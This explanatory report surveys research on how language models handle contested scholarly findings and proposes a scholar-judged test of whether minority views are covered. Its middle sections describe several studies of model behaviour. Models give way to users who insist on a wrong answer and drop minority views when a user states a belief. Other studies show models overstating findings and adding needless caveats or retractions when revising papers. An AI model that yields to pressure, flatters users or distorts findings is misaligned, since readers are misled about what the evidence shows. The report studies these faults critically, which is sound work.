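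*Unveiling Biases in AI* (Becchetti and Solferino, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to survey questions with those of Europeans. ChatGPT placed itself somewhat left of centre. People who shared its answers on the environment, civil rights and inequality placed themselves significantly further left. For the size of government, the subject closest to the split between markets and intervention, the difference was not significant.

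In the panel study by Gürdal and Torul, the models' votes also leaned in a different direction from their reasoning. The votes leaned slightly towards market-oriented economists, while the reasoning leaned towards an imitation of Acemoglu. The lean in reasoning was weak across all the propositions, as the models' average distance was 1.10 from the imitation of Acemoglu and 1.16 from the imitation of Cochrane.

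These findings can all be true because the measures capture different things. For example, a model might predict that a higher minimum wage would reduce both employment and inequality. It would then give the market-oriented answer to a question about employment, but might still recommend the policy because it gives inequality more weight. Its explanation may focus on low pay and employers' power, and so resemble an interventionist's writing even if its vote matched that of an economist in Chicago.

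Each measure also has its own neutral point. The accuracy gap is zero when a model predicts both kinds of published finding equally well, whereas the panel study compares models with particular economists. A model could therefore be neutral by one measure and lean by another.

Individual models are somewhat more consistent than the averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no worse at predicting market findings than intervention findings, which fits its large premium for market-oriented economists' votes. GPT-4o predicted intervention findings better by 13.6 points, and its reasoning was among the closest to the imitation of Acemoglu. Grok 4.1 was the only model whose reasoning leaned towards Cochrane on the propositions that divided the two imitations, and its fast version had a gap of only 1.6 points. GPT-5.2 is an exception, because it was clearly better at predicting intervention findings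 but its votes favoured neither school.

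## How firmly models word disputed findings

A model can get the direction of an effect right and still describe it more firmly than the research allows. The wording usually hardens in small steps. Here is an invented abstract about libraries and wages:

> We compared 140 Ohio towns that opened a public library between 1895 and 1915 with 140 similar towns that did not. Over the next ten years, wages rose 4% more in the library towns. We could not establish whether the libraries caused the difference.

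One summary might read:

> In 140 Ohio towns that opened libraries around 1900, wages rose 4% more over ten years than in similar towns. The study could not show that the libraries were the cause.

Another might read:

> Public libraries raise local wages, so towns that want higher pay should invest in them.

The second summary generalizes from 140 towns to libraries as a whole and states a past result as a present fact. It also presents a correlation as a cause, then bases advice on it. A reader can't tell that the study covered one state a century ago, or that its authors doubted the causal claim. Yet the summary contains no invented towns, figures or references, so a check for made-up facts could easily miss these changes.

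Models often see only a paper's abstract, so they can miss qualifications made elsewhere in the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section. In the social science and humanities journals, the claim was about equally strong throughout. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one model's ratings of one publisher's journals, and an abstract that states the claim no more strongly than the rest of the paper can still omit an important objection.

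Human authors also overgeneralise. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), about 52.5% of abstracts that evaluate AI turn a result about a particular model into a claim about AI as a whole. Several of the results below come from models that developers have since replaced, so generalising from them also needs caution.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: recommendations, results stated in the present tense, and *generics*, which describe a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most".

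Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The table shows the share of broad conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. The second request included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Writer | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
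| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made inaccuracy more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

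The paper recommends Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That advice is less well supported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose result of 40% is almost identical to ChatGPT-4.5's 41%. Claude's result fell just short of statistical significance, while ChatGPT's just reached it.

The full articles also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. University press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have done no better than the models.

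One abstract reported that healthy habits were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in a group of women, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every such habit "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a shift from past to present tense, but it also turns a correlation into a causal claim, which their scheme did not count separately. Another abstract, on government letters to residents, said only that its findings had implications for communicators, but Claude 2 advised communicators to consider more formal designs.

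This test measured faithfulness to one text, not truth. "Statins reduce heart attacks" is broader than any single trial's findings, but many trials support it. A broad statement about a contested question lacks such a body of agreeing studies.

#### Later models

In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated 18 findings from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Compared with laypeople, ChatGPT-5 rated generic claims 1.05 points more credible, and psychologists rated them 0.22 points less credible. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, while only 6% of the people did. Most people preferred "this study suggests", as DeepSeek-V3.1 usually did. These are preferences about wording,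 and a model might still summarise a real paper more carefully.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used real papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven. But in about nine out of ten answers, both larger models omitted something the experts had included. If an answer omits a qualification, it can sound too certain even when it contains no distortions.

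### Fewer critics and fewer null results

Readers often learn of a dispute from a sentence that cites someone who disagrees with a finding. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write such sentences as often as researchers do. They removed almost 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology. They then gave six models the sentences around each gap and had them write a replacement that cited real papers. Another model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

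Of the sentences written by humans, 19% were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of those written by the models. Where the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. They replaced a supporting sentence with a contrasting one in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that models support too much and criticise too little in general. The paper says that the models turn criticism into endorsement, but the models never saw the criticism. GPT-5.1 wrote supporting sentences 41% of the time overall and only 29% of the time where the human had been critical, so the surrounding text evidently steered it away from support. The "contrasting" label also covers ordinary comparisons with a weaker method, which are common in computing papers and less like a scholarly dispute.

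If the habit extends to economics, a model writing about colonial institutions would be more likely to cite the settler-mortality paper as support than to cite Albouy's critique of it.

Models also seldom suggest that an effect is absent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from scientists' own preprints. The scientists then rated the proposals, producing 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Only 0.8% of the human papers proposed that an effect did not exist, and every model proposed this much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human paper proposed a null, none of the models did. This fits the models' poor record at predicting non-significant results in economics, and it matters for questions such as whether inequality slows growth, where "no clear effect" is a serious answer.

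Social scientists rated the models' hypotheses as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in other fields did, although the differences were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that social science has too many competing theories for a model to converge on one, but the survey did not test this explanation. They found little support for the idea that the models had seen too little social science, because its vocabulary was well represented in a sample of training text. They also found little support for the idea that the hypotheses were merely obvious, because obvious hypotheses should have been rated likely to be true.

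### Searching for unhedged answers

The Google DeepMind audit *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* asked a model disputed questions directly, which the studies above did not do, and looked for contested claims stated without hedges. A Gemini model proposed a type of contested topic, drawing on fields such as nutrition, history and economic theory, and wrote questions about it in batches of 20. A program then counted how many of GPT-4o mini's answers had no hedging words. The Gemini model could test the topic again or try a new one, up to 600 questions per run. A statistical rule kept the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

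The researchers found an average of 12.0 types of question per run on which GPT-4o mini seemed to omit hedges more than a third of the time, and they confirmed 11.7 of these with 100 new questions. When they asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, they got an average of 7.5 proposals per run and confirmed fewer than one. Users therefore can't rely on a model's own account of which subjects it is overconfident about.

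The audit shows that such subjects exist, but it can't show how common they are, because the search focused on promising cases. GPT-4o mini is also an old model.

### Grading evidence while the user objects

A model's answer may be well worded at first but change during the conversation. Koneru, Joe and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), using 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires. The experts who write the report grade their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen fairly small open models had to identify the grade the experts had given.

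The models first saw only the claim. Koneru and colleagues then added a description of the evidence, a list of research gaps and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. In some versions, a user insisted on a wrong grade, doubted the right one or said that leading climate scientists disagreed with it. Besides counting correct grades, they used a score that penalises distant errors more:

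ranked probability score = Σ (*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ)², summed over the first three grades

Here *P*ₖ is the probability the model gives to grade *k* or higher, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the experts' grade is *k* or higher and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the experts chose "high", a model that puts all its probability on "medium" scores 1, and one that puts it all on "low" scores 2.

The table shows how often Mistral-7B chose the experts' grade.

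| What the model saw | No objection | User cites leading scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 52.9% | 4.3% |
| Evidence added | | 38.1% |
| Research gaps added | | 35.8% |
| Experts' explanation added | | 58.6% |

A program that always answered "high" would have scored 53.9%, slightly better than the 52.9% here, because that share of the claims was graded "high". The score in the last row is also inflated, because the experts' explanation usually states their confidence in the same standard terms. The drop to 4.3% is still striking, as is the partial recovery when the model could read the evidence.

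The Llama model's accuracy fell only slightly when the user cited scientists, from 31.8% to 28.3%, but it dropped to 14.7% when the user was sceptical. In the Llama and Gemma families, adding the research gaps tended to make models give in to the user more readily. A model that reports the limits of a finding might therefore be more likely to abandon the finding when a user challenges it.

The study can't show what confidence level models should give a contested finding in social science. No panel has assigned an official level to the settler-mortality estimate, and an answer that matched one could still be wrong. The user in the experiment was also always wrong, whereas half the specialists would agree with a user who objects to the colonial death rates. The study did find that evidence in the prompt doesn't reliably keep a small model from yielding to a confident user, and this may carry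 over to contested questions. Larger current models would need to be tested separately.

### Too many caveats

Some newer models instead hedge too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted the added qualifications that the paragraph didn't support and tracked what happened to each original claim.

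| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words of result analysis | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

The extra caution depended on the request. GPT-6 Astra added almost no qualifications when asked only to polish the text. When asked to make the text scientifically accurate, the model added about 80% as many qualifications as when asked to prepare it for review. A similar request had made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralise, so asking for accuracy can make some models overgeneralise and others add too many qualifications.

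Two doctoral students checked a sample of the changes against the full papers. Both classed 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes as retractions, its strongest corrections, and agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. Added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

In the settler-mortality debate, a useful caveat shows the reader what to doubt, as in "The estimate relies on death rates taken from elsewhere for 36 of the 64 countries." A caveat that could follow any study in economics, such as "These results may not apply in every context," is redundant.

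If a model hedges everything, readers also can't use its hedges to tell which questions are contested. When a model hedges 80% of its answers to contested questions and 10% of its answers to settled ones, a hedge makes the odds that a question is contested eight times higher. For a second model that hedges 90% of the first group and 85% of the second, a hedge raises those odds by only about 6%. The second model would pass the Google DeepMind audit more easily than the first, because the audit looked only for missing hedges on contested topics. A fair test has to include settled questions and penalise needless doubt about them.

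### What post-training may reward

Overstated claims and needless caveats could both come from the way graders score answers during post-training. Suppose a grader deducts 1 point for an overstated claim without a caveat and 0.1 points for a needless caveat. If the chance that a claim is overstated is *q*, omitting the caveat loses *q* points on average and adding it loses 0.1 × (1 − *q*). Adding it loses fewer points whenever *q* is above about 9%, so a model trained this way would hedge nearly everything. With the two penalties reversed, it would hedge only when *q* was above about 91%. A grader who can't tell contested questions from settled ones will apply the same penalties to both.

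Liao and colleagues found that two AI reviewers scored GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs 1.22 points higher out of 10 when the model had addressed likely criticisms than when it had only polished the text, even though they more often called those paragraphs too cautious. Deleting only the qualifications from four models' revisions lowered the scores by 0.82 points, though some of that drop may reflect lost content. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's more defensive paragraphs harder to read and thought their writers sounded less certain.

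If a developer used such reviewers as graders, training would probably encourage redundant caveats. Whether this happened to GPT-6 Astra is conjecture, and Liao and colleagues say they can't tell which part of its training is responsible.

The explanation for overconfident wording is also partly conjecture. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, and they cite earlier studies in which training on human ratings made models more confident or less likely to hedge. But they didn't compare the models they tested before and after post-training. ChatGPT-5's stated reason for using bare generics was that hedging can dilute the message, though GPT-4o mini's failure to describe its own habits is a reason to discount such explanations.

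The evidence suggests that models omit null hypotheses more because of their training text than because of post-training. Bao and colleagues found that base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained ones, and journals have long preferred to publish positive results.

Experiments show that rewards can change how cautious a model is. In the work on political consistency, rewarding only an even tone taught a model to hedge and refuse. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, improved a model's numerical confidence about biological hypotheses with a reward that penalised both too much and too little certainty. That method needs known outcomes, which contested questions in social science lack. A developer could instead reward a model for matching the measured split among specialists, but this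 would train it to report expert opinion rather than judge the evidence.

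## Testing whether minority scholarly views are represented

An answer can hedge carefully and still leave out one of the main positions in a dispute. To detect this, a test needs a list of the positions that belong in the answer. The test can then check how many of them the answer includes, what else it includes, and how much weight it gives each position.

### Coverage, validity and weight

Coverage and validity are both fractions:

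coverage = defensible positions in the answer ÷ all defensible positions in the field

validity = defensible positions in the answer ÷ all positions in the answer

Suppose a field has four defensible positions, and a model's answer lists five positions, three of which are among those four. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Search engineers call these measures recall and precision, and they report both because either is easy to maximise alone. A model could get full coverage by listing every opinion anyone has ever held, or perfect validity by giving only the textbook view.

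Neither fraction shows whether the answer presents a rare view as rare. A third measure compares the share of emphasis that the answer gives each position, *w*ₖ, with a target share, *t*ₖ:

weight gap = ½ Σ |*w*ₖ − *t*ₖ|

The gap is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the answer gives all its weight to positions that deserve none. The result depends on the choice of target, and there are two obvious candidates:

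| Position | Specialists who hold it | Weight the evidence justifies | Weight in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Two indefensible claims | 0% | 0% | 20% |

This answer's gap is 0.20 by the first standard and 0.30 by the second. No answer can satisfy both standards, because they are 0.20 apart. A model that reproduced the specialists' split exactly would still give position C a third of the weight its evidence deserves. The standards could differ this way if strong new evidence for C had appeared too recently to change many specialists' minds.

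Researchers can measure scholarly support for a view with a survey. Deciding what the evidence justifies is much harder, because anyone qualified to judge it probably has a view on the dispute. A test should therefore report how far a model's answers are from both the survey results and the judgment of the evidence, and name the people who made that judgment.

### Asking the public whether an answer represents them

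Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether a model's answer represented their own view. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time.

The 1,208 participants resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each answered three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

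One question in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study was whether the government should limit carbon emissions strictly or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Of 60 participants, 49 wanted strict rules, 8 wanted no regulation and 3 wanted rules that also took account of the economy. o4-mini's answer satisfied only the 49, and Llama 4 Maverick's satisfied only the 3. Each model covered one of the three viewpoints, so each scored 0.33. When viewpoints were weighted by the number of people who held them, o4-mini scored 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.05.

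Average coverage across all questions ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to just over 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.169, which suggests that a typical question had about six viewpoints and that the models satisfied a little over two of them. A reader who saw all eight answers would still have found only 69% of the viewpoints well represented.

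These low scores reflect more than the neglect of minority views. In the weighted version, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have scored 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored less than that, so the models often failed to satisfy the largest group too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier. People may also give a low rating to an answer that includes their view but mostly discusses others, so the benchmark measures satisfaction as well as inclusion. Scores for the smallest viewpoints also depend on very few raters, such as the three people in the carbon example.

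#### Coverage and neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with an earlier study of how politically slanted people found the models' answers, using the seven models and 15 political questions for which this was possible. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (coverage and perceived neutrality had a correlation of −0.41). A bland, centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits most of the positions, and readers may see bias in an answer that states several of them plainly.

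The explanation is sensible, but with seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The finding is better evidence that neutrality and coverage are different than that more of one means less of the other.

OvertonBench doesn't measure whether positions are valid, so adding absurd ones to an answer doesn't lower its score. Its questions were also deliberately chosen so that facts alone can't settle them, such as how to balance gun control against gun rights. Its scores therefore can't show how well the models it tests would cover the positions on whether inequality slows growth.

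#### When the user reveals a belief

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of positions from crowd discussions instead. Its method, PluralEval, splits people's free-form responses into non-overlapping claims, then checks how many of them a model's answer contains. Answers systematically covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

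A model that flatters users may leave out minority views. If a user says they are sure that public libraries raised wages, the model may say nothing false but omit the objection based on payroll records. A test that uses only neutral prompts will therefore overstate how well the model covers minority views for people with firm opinions.

### Counting different claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did without a list of acceptable positions and counted how many different claims models make. They gave 27 models 155 topics, including historical events and important figures from 12 countries, and phrased each request in 200 ways. The 1.7 million responses contained 70 million claims. A program grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated

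effective number of claims = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group *i*. If three claims appear equally often, the effective number is 3. If they make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the total, it is about 2.2.

In most model families, claims became more varied over the roughly three years of releases in the study. This is good news, since researchers had often warned that models would steadily narrow what people know. But every system's claims were still less varied than those in the top 40 Google results for the same topic. Models that could draw on search results produced more varied claims, while larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' own knowledge matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language Wikipedia.

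The measure doesn't check whether claims are true. An invented date adds as much diversity as a neglected theory, and small models tend to make more errors, which may explain some of their advantage. The score also rises as views get more equal shares of the claims, even when specialists are unevenly divided. In the library dispute, where specialists split 70-20-10, answers in those proportions would score 2.2, while answers that gave each camp a third of the claims would score 3 and misrepresent the field. Rising diversity makes it more likely that minority scholarly views appear somewhere in models' answers, but it isn't direct evidence that they do.

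Kirsten and colleagues avoid the problem of false claims by counting only valid answers. When they asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. They distinguish the variety in answers to ordinary questions from the variety a user can get by asking for alternatives. Stronger prompts recovered some of the missing answers, but a substantial gap remained.

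That distinction matters for scholarly dissent because a model may be able to explain the payroll objection well when asked about it, but most people who ask about libraries and wages won't know that the objection exists.

A model can express a much wider range of political views than its default answers show. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models play people with extreme political views and write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. The essays covered between under 1% of the compass, for Claude 2.1, and 67%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yet when Gemini 2.0 Flash had no role to play, its answers were well to the left on economics and strongly liberal on social questions.

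### What developers count as even-handed

AI companies run their own tests of political fairness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the first response is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

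By this standard, Llama 4 Maverick passed on 66% of pairs, GPT-5 on 89%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 94% to 97%. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A high score is weak evidence of coverage, because two equally good one-sided essays pass even if neither mentions the other side. Anthropic measures acknowledgement of opposing views separately, and the highest score there was only 46%, for Opus 4.1. This second measure is hard to interpret because needless caution can raise the score, as can fair treatment of critics. The grader rates hedging from 1 to 5, and a response counts if it probably deserves a 4 or 5, but a 5 describes an answer so heavily hedged that its position is hard to make out.

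The even-handedness test also requires roughly equal weight for both sides. The grader compares the strength of the evidence in the two responses, so if the research strongly favours one side, a model that reported it accurately could fail. This rule is reasonable for persuasive essays that users request, but not for questions about what researchers have found.

When Anthropic checked its grader against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But most pairs pass, and Anthropic's chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 implies that the two models would have agreed on about 82% by chance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two responses match in substance and presentation.

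OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores individual answers instead of pairs. It uses about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, selectively covering one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. It also gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

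OpenAI gives no passing score, and even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero for bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Selective coverage was one of the three most common faults. Charged prompts increased bias, as PluralEval's results would suggest, and charged liberal prompts increased it most.

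Selective coverage is the fault closest to low coverage as defined above. However, the grader checks for it only where it judges that several legitimate viewpoints exist, and it has no list of them. If the grader and the model being tested both learned the textbook view of growth, the grader may not flag an answer that gives only that view.

### Tests that involve scholars

In one study, *Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT*, economists in Brazilian academia rated whether ChatGPT's policy advice was orthodox (close to mainstream economics) or heterodox (closer to rival schools). The ratings showed no consistent bias in either direction. But the more heterodox the economists considered themselves, the more heterodox they tended to find the advice. The economists also disagreed about what the two terms mean.

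The average rating therefore depends partly on who answers the questionnaire. A mostly orthodox panel might have found an orthodox bias in the same advice. Scholars are probably better at judging whether an answer describes their own position correctly than whether it is fair overall.

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and had them answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. On a typical question, the philosophers' own answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' imitations. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it imitated.

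The models also exaggerated how strongly a philosopher's specialism predicts their views. In a large survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' imitations, the average difference was 69 points. The real philosophers had answered only about a fifth of the questions, mostly in areas they knew, so the comparison is rough.

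Imitating individuals is also a different task from describing a debate, because a model might fail to guess what a particular philosopher thinks but still list the main positions correctly. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a simpler exercise in which the philosopher David Freeborn had models give their own answers to a survey of philosophers. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers.

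*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only four met its criteria for studying how well models cover a range of viewpoints, and all four used a general population as the standard. No one seems to have published a test in which researchers in a field were asked whether a model's answer includes their positions.

### A test with scholars as judges

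Researchers could build such a test mostly from existing methods. They would start by choosing perhaps 30 empirical questions, about 20 of them contested. The contested questions could come from published exchanges between scholars, such as the debate over whether settler deaths can be used to measure the effect of institutions. The wording should be narrow enough to expose the disagreement, since nearly everyone agrees that institutions matter. The remaining questions should be settled, so that the test penalizes a model that reports competing camps in every field.

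#### Sampling the field

The organisers would next decide who belongs to the field. A mailing list built from citations to a famous paper would reach few of its critics. A better list would include everyone who has published research on the question in the past 15 years, in any language, including in regional journals and working papers. The organisers would then select set numbers of researchers from elite departments, other universities, and institutions such as central banks and statistical offices.

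They should also record who specialises in the exact question, because this can matter more than the department. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* tabulates philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already filled them according to its forecast of the choice:

| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers in the main sample | 31% | 39% |
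| Philosophers in a narrower set of departments, probably more elite | 28% | 43% |
| Decision theorists in the main sample | 21% | 73% |

Support for two boxes rose by 4 points when the sample was limited to the narrower set of departments, and by 34 points when it was limited to specialists. This result comes from one puzzle and only 48 specialists, but it shows that a "majority of the field" can depend heavily on who is counted as part of the field.

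Rare views require large samples. If a share *s* of scholars holds a position, the chance that a random sample of *n* scholars includes none of them is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a position with 5% support, a sample of 60 has about a 4.6% chance of missing it, but would typically include only three people who hold it. To have a 95% chance of including at least ten, the sample needs about 310 scholars. At a 10% response rate, that means inviting about 3,100, more than many specialities have. A more efficient approach would be to send the whole field a very short survey to estimate the shares, then recruit extra judges from the small camps.

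#### Finding the positions and judging the answers

Each scholar would write a short statement of their position and the main reason for it, then vote on other scholars' statements. A program could then group scholars who vote alike, as in OvertonBench. The organisers would still need a rule for deciding which groups' positions are defensible. It should not be a simple majority vote, because that would let the largest camp exclude its critics.

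Asking scholars two further questions would make the results more useful. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers in language technology to state their own views and guess their colleagues', because a few dominant voices can mislead a field about what its members believe. If economists overestimate support for the leading view, a model that also does so may have learned the mistake from them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked members of the public whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's, then compared how well models' summaries represented those who said yes with how well they represented everyone else. The same comparison would work for scholars.

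The models would then answer four versions of each question, each several times: a plain question, two from users who favour opposite sides, and a request for the main competing positions. The plain version would show what ordinary users see, and the last would show which positions the models can describe but leave out of their plain answers.

Scholars from each camp would judge only the passages about their own position, without knowing which model wrote them. An answer would count as covering a position if most judges from that camp agreed that it correctly stated their view and their main reason for it. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, but its published test uses a model as the judge. Scholars from rival camps should check the same passages for errors, since a camp may be happy with a summary that exaggerates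 its evidence.

A program could help sort the passages. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares models' essays with essays from public debates in the *New York Times* and *Boston Review*, checked its automated judge against people. The judge matched human decisions about whether two arguments overlapped 93% of the time, on a coarse scale, but it assigned the same overall stance as a human reader to only 14 of 20 essays. Based on this limited evidence, a program can find the passages about a camp's argument, but people should decide what those passages say.

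#### Scoring

Coverage and validity follow directly from the judges' decisions. To measure weight, the organisers could give each answer to readers who don't know the field and ask them to estimate what share of specialists holds each position. This captures the impression that an answer leaves, which a word count might miss. Here is how four answers to the library question might score, if specialists split 70% yes, 20% uncertain and 10% no:

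| Answer | Readers' impression (yes, uncertain, no) | Coverage | Validity | Weight gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yes | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Equal space for yes and no | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All three camps, plus a claim that the ledgers are forgeries | 55%, 15%, 10%, with 20% for forgery | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| The specialists' actual split | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

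The flat yes has lower coverage than the two-sided answer but a smaller weight gap, because it exaggerates a large majority, while the two-sided answer presents a view held by one scholar in ten as if half the field held it. The third answer has full coverage and the smallest weight gap, but it alone repeats a fringe claim. Averaging the three measures into one score would hide these differences.

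The test would also need a human baseline. The same judges could score anonymised textbook passages and survey articles on the same questions. If textbooks covered only 40% of the positions, a model that covered 40% would be no worse than what students already read.

### Training models to cover more positions

Training on scholars' real opinions does not necessarily preserve their disagreements. Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model on 3,434 philosophers' answers, rewarding it for preferring each philosopher's actual position to the opposite one. The model became better at reproducing how views on different questions correlate. But its imitations of the philosophers became more uniform, and the number of questions on which it gave all of them the same answer rose from 7 to 15.

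Some training aims to reduce the flattery that narrows answers. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a method that made a model less sycophantic on four datasets. One dataset presents the same personal conflict twice, once from each person's side, to measure how often a model assures both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The new method had the lowest rate of this error, and the resulting model was about as likely to blame both narrators as to excuse both. The results concern personal advice and don't measure coverage of scholarly views, but the test could naturally be extended by asking a scholarly question once from each camp's side.

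Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained for coverage directly. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a program scores them:

reward = *a* × coverage + *b* × uniqueness + a small bonus for correct format

Coverage is the share of perspectives on a reference list that the program can match one to one with perspectives in the answer. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that remain after the program merges near-duplicates, which penalizes repeating one idea in different words. The constants *a* and *b* set how much each part counts.

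A separate program then estimated how well answers to new prompts expressed each reference perspective. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for several perspectives | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

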